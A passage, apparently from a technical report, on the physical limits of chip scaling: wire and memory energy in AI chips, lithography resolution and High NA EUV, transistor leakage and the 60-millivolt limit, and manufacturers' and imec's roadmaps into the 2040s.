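CV² = 0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² ≈ 10⁻¹³ joules

into heat, which is 0.1 picojoules, or 100 femtojoules. The average for a stream of random bits is a quarter of that, about 25 femtojoules per bit. Half of the bits are the same as the bit before and leave the wire's voltage alone, and each change of voltage costs ½CV². Projections from the industry's 2011 roadmap, which *Device Considerations for Nanophotonic CMOS Global Interconnects* (2012) uses, have a somewhat lower capacitance of 0.14 picofarads per millimetre at 0.68 volts, and give about 65 femtojoules for a full cycle.

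By comparison, Miller puts the energy of switching a logic gate at between 0.05 and 3 femtojoules, so charging and discharging a millimetre of wire takes at least 30 times as much energy, and perhaps 2,000 times as much. He also cites an estimate that a wire only about three times as long as a transistor is wide uses as much energy as the transistor. Nearly all signals travel further than that, so he concludes that most of the energy chips use for active work goes into communication.

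This was less of a problem while supply voltages were falling, because the energy per millimetre is proportional to the square of the voltage. Voltages have now nearly stopped falling because lower ones would let too much current leak through transistors that are meant to be off.

### Why data movement dominates in AI chips

An AI system spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, and each multiplication needs numbers from memory. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) presented energy use at the 45 nm node, using figures Mark Horowitz published in 2014. DRAM in this table is main memory, which sits on separate chips.

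| Operation on a 32-bit number | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add, floating point | 0.9 |
| Multiply, floating point | 3.7 |
| Read from a small memory beside the arithmetic | 5 |
| Read from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip | 50 |
| Read from DRAM | 640 |

A multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules. Fetching a number from DRAM takes about 140 times as much energy. Designers therefore try to fetch each number once, keep it near the arithmetic circuits, and use it for as many calculations as they can.

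Shortening numbers saves proportionally more energy in arithmetic than in moving data. A circuit multiplies two numbers much as a person does by hand, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the length. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit whole-number multiplication takes about a fifteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. Moving 8 bits takes a quarter of the energy of moving 32.

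The absolute numbers are old. Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a DRAM access in a January 2026 talk, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same range for 64 bits. Both also rely on Horowitz, and the lower end is about twice his 640 picojoules for a 32-bit read. Newer memory uses less energy. Miller's table gives 5 picojoules per bit for 2017, or 160 for a 32-bit number, a quarter of Horowitz's figure. Most of that energy still goes into moving the data, because the memory cell itself stores only about 0.01 picojoules per bit.

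*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives more recent estimates for whole chips. The logic for one multiplication and addition uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, while the whole chip uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. Better transistors alone therefore can't make these chips much more energy efficient. If logic uses 1 picojoule out of 10, even transistors that used no energy would save only a tenth of the total.

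One way to save energy is to keep data on the chip. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor from most of a silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) measured the energy needed to send data between parts of this processor. It was significantly less than the energy needed to send data between NVIDIA's H100 chips or between chips from another company, Groq, provided the AI model fit on the wafer.

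Signals can also be sent as light instead of by charging a wire. A detector produces about one electron for each photon it absorbs, so the light only has to generate enough charge to raise the voltage of the detector and the gate connected to it. That charge is the same whether the light has travelled a centimetre or ten metres. Miller argued that optical links over such distances could eventually use about 10 femtojoules per bit, compared with picojoules for the links of 2016. This was a research goal, and much of the energy in existing optical links went into amplifiers and timing circuits rather than light. Light is also poorly suited to the shortest connections, because optical channels on a chip are 0.2 to 3 micrometres wide by Miller's figures, which is far too wide for the dense wiring between neighbouring gates.

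### Why light cannot print arbitrarily small features

Manufacturers pattern a chip by photolithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project the image of a mask onto it, wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and then etch the pattern into the material below. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the image can be.

Maxwell's equations make light a wave, and because the equations are linear, two overlapping beams of light simply add. Where two beams from different directions meet on the wafer, they reinforce each other along some lines and cancel along others. If they arrive at angles θ₁ and θ₂ from the vertical, the bright lines are spaced

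p = λ / (n sin θ₁ − n sin θ₂)

apart, where λ is now the wavelength in a vacuum and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. A lens can only deliver beams up to some largest angle. The value of n sin θ at that angle is its numerical aperture, NA. The most widely separated beams come from opposite edges of the lens, where the difference in the formula is 2NA, so the finest spacing is λ/(2NA). A line takes up half of that spacing. Engineers write the result as

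smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where k₁, which has nothing to do with the scaling factor k, describes how well the process uses the lens. For repeating lines in a single exposure it can't be less than 0.25, and factories usually work somewhat above that.

| Light source | Wavelength | NA | Feature at k₁ = 0.25 | Feature at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 43 nm |
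| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 12 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 7 nm |

In air, the numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed one. Immersion machines exceed this limit by filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which has a higher refractive index. EUV machines improve resolution much more by using light with a wavelength 14 times shorter. Almost everything absorbs that light, including air and glass, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Increasing their NA from 0.33 to 0.55 makes features 1.7 times smaller, and about 2.8 times as many would fit in the same area if everything else shrank to match.

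Diffraction limits how close together the lines in one exposure can be, but a factory can expose the same layer more than once. Immersion lithography at k₁ = 0.25 prints lines 71 nm apart, and printing a second set in the gaps reduces the spacing to about 36 nm. Manufacturers can also coat the sides of each printed line with another material and then remove the original line, which leaves two thinner lines. They used these techniques, called multiple patterning, to keep shrinking wires for years after 193 nm light had reached its single-exposure limit.

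Each extra round of patterning adds exposures, coatings or etching steps, and often another mask. The rounds also have to line up. If a second set of lines is meant to leave gaps of 20 nm but lands 3 nm to one side, some gaps will be 17 nm wide and others 23 nm, and the wires will differ in capacitance. More steps create more chances for a defect, which lowers the yield. As in Moore's 1965 calculation, a denser chip is worth making only if the gain from density outweighs the loss of working chips.

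### High-aperture machines in 2026

The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines, and Intel was the first to use the high-aperture version, called High NA. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) reported that a faster model passed Intel's acceptance tests in December 2025. The new model processes up to 175 wafers an hour and aligns one layer with the next to within 0.7 nm.

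ASML's press release *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (15 July 2026) announced that Intel was using High NA to make some of the Panther Lake laptop processors it sells. Intel prints only certain layers with High NA, and has qualified its ordinary EUV machines to print the same layers with about equal yields. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, adds that the ordinary machines need several steps where High NA needs one. Intel's use of High NA is good evidence that the machines are reliable enough for production, but these chips are no denser than the ones Intel could already make.

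The business case for High NA depends on whether one expensive exposure costs less than several ordinary ones. Cutress puts the price of a High NA machine at $380 million. If it processed 175 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, it would make 7 million wafer exposures in five years, and the purchase price alone would come to about $54 per exposure. Real machines spend time idle or under repair, so the true figure would be higher.

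High NA also has a drawback for large chips. Its mirrors shrink the mask's image twice as much in one direction as ordinary EUV machines do, so one exposure with a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual area. Each of the two dies in NVIDIA's Blackwell processors is about as large as an ordinary exposure allows. To print a die that large with High NA, a manufacturer has to join two exposures very precisely, which is called stitching. In September 2026 Intel said it offers stitching to customers and is working with ASML and other firms on 6-by-12-inch masks, which would restore the full area. It also said it had put more than a million wafers through High NA machines, including wafers for tests and research as well as products.

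Other manufacturers are following. Maruccia reported in *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy* that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had installed one of the faster machines. Chen (2026) writes in *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* that ASML is preparing TSMC and Samsung to adopt the technology next.

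## How do quantum effects and heat limit a small transistor?

The smaller a transistor is, the harder it is to turn off. Electrons tunnel through a gate insulator a few atoms thick, and in a channel a few nanometres long they tunnel directly from source to drain. Heat also gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them, which limits how far engineers can lower the voltage. In the mid-2000s, leakage through the insulator and over the barrier ended Dennard scaling, although transistors kept getting smaller.

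### Energy bands

Transistors depend on quantum mechanics to work. In an isolated atom, an electron can have only certain energies. When many atoms join in a crystal, each of those energies spreads into a band of closely spaced levels, and some bands have a gap between them with no levels. A level holds at most two electrons, so electrons fill the bands from the bottom up.

A full band carries no current, since for every electron moving one way, another moves the opposite way. An electric field can't change this because the band has no empty levels for electrons to move into. A metal always conducts because its highest occupied band is only partly full. In pure silicon, one band is almost full and the next, the conduction band, is almost empty, with a gap of 1.1 electronvolts between them. Phosphorus atoms in the source supply electrons to its conduction band. The gate voltage controls the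 energy of the conduction band in the channel. Raising the band creates a barrier that few electrons can cross, and lowering it lets electrons flow in from the source.

The size of the gap limits how completely a transistor can turn off, because heat always lifts a few electrons across it. The largest possible ratio of "on" current to "off" current is roughly exp(E_g/2k_BT), where E_g is the gap. For silicon at room temperature, this is about two billion. Bilayer graphene, two sheets of carbon each one atom thick, has no gap until an electric field opens one of at most 0.26 electronvolts, for which the estimate is only about 150. Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026) simulated a transistor with a bilayer graphene channel and found a ratio of about 100 in *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*.

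### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

Quantum mechanics describes an electron as a wave that gives the probability of finding it at each place. At a barrier too high for the electron to climb, the wave doesn't stop but dies away exponentially inside. If the barrier is thin, some of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron may appear there. The probability is roughly

P ≈ exp(−2d√(2mU) / ħ)

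where d is the thickness of the barrier, U is its height above the electron's energy, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The effective mass m takes account of how the material changes the electron's response to a force. For silicon dioxide, U is about 3 electronvolts and m is a little under half the mass of a free electron. Thinning the insulator by 0.2 nm therefore multiplies the leakage by about ten.

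Over about four decades, manufacturers thinned the insulator from about 100 nm to 1.2 nm, or five atoms. In *The High-k Solution* (2007), Intel engineers Bohr, Chau and colleagues wrote that electrons began to trickle through it in chips made in 2001, and that the trickle was about 100 times stronger in chips made two years later. By the formula above, removing 0.4 nm, less than the width of two silicon atoms, is enough for such an increase. Manufacturers stopped thinning the insulator with the 2003 generation of chips.

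Engineers got around this limit with a different insulator. The gate's control of the channel depends on capacitance per unit area, which is ε/d, so a material with a larger ε can be thicker and still draw the same charge into the channel at the same voltage. Such materials are called high-k, after another symbol for the dielectric constant, which is ε relative to its value in a vacuum. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* reported an estimate that the new hafnium-based insulators had a constant six to eight times as high. At six times, a layer 6 nm thick has the same capacitance as 1 nm of silicon dioxide. Hafnium oxide presents a lower barrier to electrons, so each nanometre stops fewer of them, but the extra thickness more than compensates. Bohr and colleagues reported that leakage through the gate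 fell by a factor of more than ten. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* gives a factor of more than 25 for n-type transistors and more than 1,000 for p-type.

Chip makers started looking for a replacement insulator in the mid-1990s, and Intel began volume production in 2007. In early tests, charge got stuck in tiny gaps in the new insulator, so a device behaved differently each time it switched. Intel solved this by building the layer one sheet of atoms at a time. Vibrations in the new material also slowed the electrons in the channel, and the silicon gate above it made the transistor harder to turn on. A metal gate fixed both problems, but n-type and p-type transistors needed different metals.

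### Tunnelling from source to drain

When the transistor is off, the barrier in the channel is only a few tenths of an electronvolt high, so electrons can tunnel much further through it than through the insulator. If the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts high, about one electron in five million has enough energy to cross over it at room temperature. The effective mass of an electron in silicon can be as low as 0.19 of a free electron's. With that value, the tunnelling formula predicts that tunnelling increases tenfold for every 0.8 nm by which the channel shrinks. When the channel is about 5.5 nm long, as many electrons tunnel through the barrier as climb over it. In a shorter channel, most of the leakage is tunnelling, and the gate loses much of its ability to stop the leakage.

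*MoS2 transistors with 1-nanometer gate lengths* (Desai, Madhvapathy and Sachid, 2016) gives a limit of about 5 nm for silicon gates, which agrees with this simple estimate. Heavier electrons tunnel less. In molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a material that forms sheets three atoms thick, the effective mass is about 0.55, and the same calculation gives a limit of 3.2 nm. *Fundamental miniaturization limits for MOSFETs with a monolayer MoS2 channel* (Strikha, Yelisieiev and Morozovska, 2021) uses a fuller theoretical model and gives 2.5 to 3 nm. But heavier electrons also carry less current when the transistor is on.

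In 2024 Intel presented silicon transistors close to these lengths, with gates 6 nm long and channels as thin as 1.5 nm. According to *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024), a gate that short left too little room for all the layers that normally set the threshold voltage. A thin channel helps because the gate can control all of it, while in a thick one the drain's voltage lowers the barrier in the parts the gate can't control. Semiconductor Digest reported on the same work that thinning the silicon below 4 nm brought very little further benefit.

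Transistors made from other materials have worked at smaller sizes. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) describes a carbon nanotube transistor with a 5 nm gate that needed 73 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, compared with an ideal of about 60 millivolts. Desai and colleagues used a carbon nanotube 1 nm across as the gate for a channel of MoS₂ two layers thick. Their device needed about 65 millivolts and carried about a million times more current when on than when off. With a channel 12 nm thick, the required voltage rose to 170 millivolts, and at 31 nm the transistor would not turn off.

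A transistor with a 1 nm gate is much longer than 1 nm. When the device of Desai and colleagues is off, the gate's field spreads sideways and blocks about 3.9 nm of the channel. *Quantum Transport Simulation of Sub-1-nm Gate Length Monolayer MoS2 Transistors* (2024) gives the distance between the contacts as around 500 nm. In *Physical insights into the operation of a 1-nm gate length transistor* (2019), Perucchini, Marin and colleagues simulated devices with the same gate but with the 5 to 20 nm channels that a dense chip would need. All of these devices turned off less sharply than the ideal, because of tunnelling and the influence of the drain.

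### Why 60 millivolts

A transistor with a perfect insulator and a long channel would still leak, because heat spreads the energies of the electrons in the source. The share of electrons with at least an energy E above the bottom of the conduction band is about exp(−E/k_BT), so the current over a barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Raising the gate voltage by V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the electron's charge. Below the threshold, the current therefore grows no faster than

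I ∝ exp(qV / k_BT)

For a tenfold change the exponent must change by ln 10, or 2.303, which takes

V = (k_BT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV

Engineers call the voltage needed for a tenfold change the subthreshold swing. Some of the gate voltage drops across the insulator instead of moving the channel, so the full expression is

swing = 60 mV × (1 + C_s/C_ins)

where C_s is the capacitance of the silicon under the gate and C_ins that of the insulator. A better insulator brings the swing closer to 60 millivolts but never below it.

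Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage at zero gate voltage by 10^(100/60), or about 46. A chip might use 100 watts for switching and lose 0.1 watts to leakage over the barrier. Suppose its designers lower the supply and threshold voltages together to keep the transistors at about the same speed. Switching power falls with the square of the supply voltage, while leakage power is the leakage current times the supply voltage.

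| Supply voltage | Switching power | Leakage power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 100 W | 0.1 W | 100 W |
| 0.9 V | 81 W | 4 W | 85 W |
| 0.8 V | 64 W | 172 W | 236 W |

The first reduction saves 15 watts, and the second more than doubles the power. The industry could lower voltages through the 1990s because leakage was still a tiny share of total power. Designers could lower only the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage unchanged, but the transistors would then carry less current when on and switch more slowly.

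Manufacturers faced this trade-off. Bohr and colleagues wrote that for many years each generation raised the "on" current by about 30 percent and the leakage from source to drain about threefold. In an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold by only 29 millivolts triples the leakage. Electronic Design's *Transistor Recovers From Midlife Crisis With Fundamental Material Changes* reported Intel's finding that leakage of all kinds made up a quarter of total chip power by 2004. The most advanced silicon transistors now run at 0.7 to 0.9 volts, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play*, compared with 1.8 volts for leading chips in 1999.

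### Random variation

Designers also need a margin because no two small transistors are identical. One cause is chance variation in the number of dopant atoms. Suppose a channel should contain 100 of them, which account for 0.2 volts of the threshold. The number typically varies by √100, or ten atoms, which shifts the threshold by 20 millivolts. A chip with 10 billion such transistors will contain about ten whose threshold is at least 120 millivolts too low, and each of them leaks at least 100 times as much current as intended. About ten others have a threshold at least 120 millivolts too high and switch slowly. For these slow transistors to work, the designer has to keep the supply voltage higher than a typical transistor needs.

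Meindl described a similar effect in early-1980s chips, whose resistors were made of many small silicon crystals. Shorter resistors contained fewer crystals, so their resistance varied more.

Newer transistors avoid much of the dopant problem by leaving a very thin channel almost undoped, but they are sensitive to the channel's dimensions. An electron confined to a layer of thickness t has an energy of at least about h²/(8mt²), where h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's effective mass. In a silicon ribbon 1.5 nm thick, losing a single layer of atoms raises that energy enough to shift the threshold by roughly 30 millivolts, which changes the leakage about threefold. Naveh and Likharev, in *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, modelled silicon transistors with channels as short as 8 nm and found that they could work well, but that changing the channel length by a nanometre noticeably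 moved the threshold.

### How Dennard scaling ended

Dennard's rule requires a thinner insulator and a lower voltage each time transistors shrink. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer thin the insulator or lower the voltage at the old rate. High-k insulators eased the thickness problem but not the voltage problem, because the thermal voltage does not depend on the gate's material.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors so that twice as many fit on a chip lowers the energy per switch only to about 0.7 times its old value, so the chip produces 1.4 times as much heat at the same clock speed. If manufacturers also raised the clock speed, as they had done for decades, the chip would produce about twice as much heat.

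Cooling a chip that runs much hotter is difficult and expensive, so clock speeds levelled off. Intel's processors went from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. *Moore's Law, past and future* attributes the slowdown to heat and adds that it ended a period of about two decades in which computer power grew more than a thousandfold.

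Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Intel's first chips with high-k insulators had either two cores and 410 million transistors or four cores and 820 million. Two cores can do twice the work of one for about twice the power, whereas doubling the clock speed of one core takes a higher voltage and so more than twice the power. But extra cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. This is easy for the multiplication of large grids of numbers in AI, but not for many older programs.

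Adding cores does not solve the heat problem. If the voltage and clock speed stay fixed for four generations, a chip of the same size holds 16 times as many transistors, each using about a quarter of the energy per switch. Within the original power limit, only about a quarter of the transistors can be active at full speed. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. The real shortfall was smaller because voltages continued to fall slowly and designers found other savings. Designers can also fill that area with memory, which switches less often, or with specialized circuits that run only when a program needs them.

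Moore's law in the strict sense continued, because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip. Gazettabyte, a site that covers optical communications, noted that they were now shrinking transistors more to reduce the cost of each device than to improve its performance. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip no longer automatically brought large gains in speed and energy efficiency.

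### Transistors meant to beat the thermal limit

A transistor with a swing well below 60 millivolts could run at a lower voltage without leaking more. Going from 0.8 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy per switch by a factor of seven. Researchers have tried to lower the swing mainly by changing how electrons enter the channel or how strongly the gate acts on it.

A tunnel transistor does the former. In an ordinary transistor, the leakage consists of the most energetic electrons in the source, whose energies have no sharp upper limit. A tunnel transistor takes its electrons from the full band of a p-type source, where the band gap sets such a limit because it contains no levels. When the gate lowers the channel's conduction band to the top of the full band, electrons start to tunnel across. The current can then rise more steeply with gate voltage than heat would allow in an ordinary transistor.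 Usually, though, few electrons get through, and the small current is slow to charge the next gate.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tackled the low current by joining gallium antimonide and indium arsenide, whose bands line up so that the tunnelling barrier is very thin. According to Dumé (2024), in *Vertical-nanowire transistors defeat the Boltzmann tyranny*, their transistor is a vertical wire 6 nm in diameter that runs at 0.3 volts with a swing below 60 millivolts, and performs about 20 times better than other tunnel transistors of its type. In August 2026, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University announced a tunnel transistor made from very thin layers of bismuth and indium selenide. According to the university's press release, *PolyU develops quantum-tunnelling field-effect transistor* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), it switches over a gate range of 160 millivolts instead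 of 800, with a high output current. If a whole circuit could run on 160 millivolts, its switching energy would fall by a factor of 25, but the announcement concerns single devices, and a circuit also needs a voltage margin for noise and variation.

A negative-capacitance transistor instead makes the gate act more strongly on the channel. Part of its insulator is a ferroelectric, a material whose charged atoms shift together into one of two stable positions. Between those positions, adding charge lowers the voltage across the layer, which makes C_ins negative in the formula for the swing. The bracket can then be less than one. If C_ins is −2C_s, for example, the swing is 30 millivolts.

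But C_s changes as the transistor turns on. If it grows larger than the magnitude of C_ins, the bracket becomes negative and the device is unstable. It then jumps between states at one voltage when the voltage is rising and at another when it is falling, which is useful in a memory but not in a logic switch. Awale and colleagues cite this objection, raised by Cao and Banerjee, as a reason why conventional designs are impractical. In their own simulated device, the ferroelectric strengthens the field that opens the band gap of bilayer graphene. The swing was 15 millivolts at room temperature, compared with about 900 for the same channel with an ordinary insulator. But the gap is so small that the transistor still passes about a hundredth of its "on" current when off, which is far too much for a chip with billions of switches. Cooling it to 100 kelvin raised the ratio of on to off current to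 about 390,000. Awale and colleagues propose materials with larger adjustable gaps but have not yet modelled them.

Defects can also cancel the advantage of new materials. Sawant, Lara and Léonard (2025), in *Non-ideal subthreshold swing in aligned carbon nanotube transistors*, note that nanotube transistors often have a swing three to four times the thermal limit. Their simulations suggest that a few charge traps per nanotube are enough to cause this. Even a device that could in principle have a swing below 60 millivolts needs surfaces nearly free of such traps.

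The evidence for tunnel transistors is stronger because researchers have built and measured them, but they are not close to replacing silicon. In the MIT device, a variation of one nanometre affects performance, and the p-type version does not yet match the n-type one, although CMOS logic needs both. Gallium and indium also contaminate silicon production lines. Natarajan writes in *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip* that the industry needs transistors that perform well at less than 0.3 volts, and lists tunnel and negative-capacitance designs as candidates worth exploring.

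## How are chips still becoming denser, and how far do the roadmaps go?

Chips are still becoming denser, but most of the gain now comes from rearranging and stacking their parts, and little from shrinking them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says its next full generation will fit about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, whereas a classical step of Moore's law doubled the number.

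### What "2 nm" refers to

The "2 nm" in the name of a process node is a label, not the size of anything on the chip. Manufacturers get each new name by multiplying the last one by about 0.7, because shrinking a circuit's length and width by that factor halves its area. The names have kept to this rule (14, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2) even though the dimensions on the chip have not. Below 2 nm the industry uses ångströms, which are tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is a "1.4 nm" node.

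Two distances describe a chip better than its node name does. The metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and the gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 22 nm for the 2 nm node. The figures come from imec, a Belgian research centre where the large chip makers develop future processes together. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives a slightly wider metal pitch of 24 to 26 nm, based on another imec chart.

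Designers assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks such as an AND gate. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, and its height depends on how many wires, or tracks, run across it. Six tracks spaced 22 nm apart make a cell 132 nm high. Engineers can therefore shrink a cell without shrinking any transistor or wire if they can make it work with fewer tracks.

Node names don't reliably rank processes from different companies either. According to Volný's *CEO Intelu*, the tightest metal pitch in Intel's 18A process, a "1.8 nm" node, is 36 nm. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC achieves 32.5 nm in a process roughly comparable to other companies' 5 or 6 nm nodes. Intel can use wider spacing because 18A moves the power wiring to the other side of the wafer.

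### Fins, nanosheets and power from the back

A gate that sits on top of a flat channel loses control of the deeper silicon to the drain as the channel gets shorter. In the 2010s manufacturers dealt with this by making the channel a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. This reduced leakage and let the transistor work at a lower gate voltage. But manufacturers can make fins only so tall, and fins that stand too close together interfere with each other electrically.

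Nanosheet transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. Designers can also make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power, while a transistor made of fins has to use a whole number of fins.

Samsung introduced this structure in 2022, three years before Intel and TSMC. Its yields were so low and unpredictable that the first version went mainly into niche products such as cryptocurrency-mining chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

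Wiring also crowds the chip. Power has traditionally come in from the top, through 15 or more layers of metal, and the power wires take up room that signal wires could use. They also lose voltage. A processor that draws 700 watts at 0.7 volts takes a current of 1,000 amperes, so a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 50 millivolts, or 7 percent of the supply.

Manufacturers can avoid much of this by thinning the wafer and bringing the power in from the back. TSMC's A16 process, which is essentially an improved N2 with backside power, gives an idea of how much this helps. TSMC claims 7 to 10 percent more density for A16 and either 8 to 10 percent more speed or 15 to 20 percent less power.

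### Stacking the two halves of CMOS

In CMOS logic, n-type and p-type transistors sit side by side, and the gap between them adds to the height of every cell. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, from imec, explains that the gap then no longer adds to the cell's height.

Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, reports that nanosheet cells can shrink no further than 5.5 tracks, while CFET cells can shrink to 3. Estimates of the gain in density vary. Mujtaba reports that CFETs are 1.6 to 1.8 times as dense as nanosheets, and Always Be Curious cites Intel experiments that shrank logic by 30 to 50 percent, making it 1.4 to 2 times as dense.

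CFETs do not necessarily make a circuit faster, whereas under Dennard scaling a denser circuit was automatically faster. Smaller cells need narrower sheets, which carry less current, and unwanted capacitance makes up a larger share of the total. imec simulated how quickly a signal travelled round a ring of 15 inverters, the simplest logic gates. At the A7 node, CFETs could match the speed of N2's nanosheets if designers trimmed the capacitance around the gate. A5 and A3 needed further changes to keep up that speed. One was an insulating wall beside the transistors, and another was different crystal orientations for the n-type and p-type silicon, which raised the current by up to 20 percent.

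The lower transistor in each pair is also hard to reach with a metal contact. In 2026 imec presented a way to contact it from the back that raised its current fivefold and the share of working lower transistors from 45 to 85 percent. This is good progress for a laboratory, but a processor with 10 billion transistors can tolerate only a handful of failures. TSMC has shown a working CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

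### Channels a few atoms thick

Imec plans to replace the silicon in stacked transistors in the 2040s with two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide, because they can form thinner working channels than silicon can.

The best evidence that a factory could make such transistors comes from a joint experiment by imec, ASML and TSMC. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that they built both types on a standard 300 mm wafer with production tools, and that 94 percent of the devices worked. The gates were 28 nm long and 50 nm apart. Silicon transistors at N2 are already closer together than that, so the experiment is evidence that these transistors can be manufactured, but not yet that they would make chips denser.

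### Stacked chips and the memory problem

Manufacturers can also stack or join finished pieces of silicon. NVIDIA joins the two dies of its Blackwell processors to get round the limit on how large an area can be exposed at once. Huawei's "logic folding" arranges circuits in layers, and 凤凰网 reports that the first phone processor to use it is 53.5 percent denser than before, at 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

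Density figures count the transistors above each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. If a company stacks two equal layers of transistors, it doubles the density but has to process twice as much silicon, so a transistor doesn't become cheaper. Two active layers also give off twice the heat through the same surface.

Stacking is most useful for memory, which has almost stopped shrinking. A processor's fast memory, called SRAM, stores each bit in a cell that usually has six transistors. A large chip has hundreds of millions of these cells, and even the weakest have to work, so random variation between small transistors matters more than in logic. SRAM cells are also already tightly packed, so better layout would save less space. In the imec figures Mujtaba reproduces, a cell took up 0.023 to 0.025 square micrometres at the 7 nm node of 2018, and its area was roughly stable by the 3 nm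 node of 2023.

Memory that doesn't shrink limits how much denser the whole chip can get. Suppose half of a chip is logic and half is memory, and a new process doubles the density of the logic only. The chip shrinks to three quarters of its old area, so its overall density rises by a third. If the logic density doubles again, the chip takes up 62.5 percent of its original area, and memory fills four fifths of the smaller chip.

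This hurts AI chips because they save a lot of energy by keeping data near the circuits that do the arithmetic. In an approach imec calls CMOS 2.0, a company would make the logic with the newest process and the memory with a cheaper one, on separate layers, then bond the layers together. imec also wants to place memory in the interposer, the slab of silicon beneath the chips that today only carries wires between them. In its roadmap, the density of that memory rises from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 around 2041.

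### What manufacturers are making and promising

Three companies now make 2 nm-class chips. Samsung started its SF2 process around the middle of 2025, Intel started 18A that November on a development line in Oregon, and TSMC began volume production of N2 at two factories in December. The table lists the gains that Intel and TSMC state for their processes, collected by Tom's Hardware. Designers can choose more speed, lower power, or some of each.

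| Step | Production | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3 to 18A | 2025 | 1.3× | 15% more per watt | – |
| Intel 18A to 14A | 2028, tentative | 1.3× | 15–20% more | 25–35% less |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× | 8–10% more | 15–20% less |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.2× | 10–15% more | 25–30% less |
| TSMC A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06× (logic only) | – | – |

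A14 should arrive about two and a half years after N2. At that pace, density gains of 20 percent per generation would double density roughly every ten years, a growth rate of about 8 percent a year. Logic density grew by about 50 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Doubling density by shrinking alone means reducing every length by 29 percent, while a 20 percent gain requires a reduction of only 9 percent.

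At the same clock speed, a transistor in A14 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than one in N2. A14 also fits 1.2 times as many transistors into the same area, so the heat per unit area falls by 10 to 16 percent. If a designer takes the extra speed instead, each transistor uses as much power as in N2, and the heat per unit area rises by 20 percent.

These are the manufacturers' own projections, and their schedules have moved in both directions. TSMC's A16 slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. But *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 was progressing faster in July 2026 than N2 had at the same stage. Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029, according to Blogspan's *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*.

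### imec's roadmap to the 2040s

Press accounts put imec's "0.3 nm" node, A3, in either 2038 or 2040 because two imec roadmaps circulated in 2026. Imec's new chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented the one with the 2038 date in May. Mujtaba and DonanımHaber used the other, which gives 2040. The dates in the May roadmap are more optimistic. Mujtaba writes that the years in the other roadmap refer to the end of development and not to production, but this can't explain its later date, because development has to finish before production starts. The dimensions below are also from the May roadmap.

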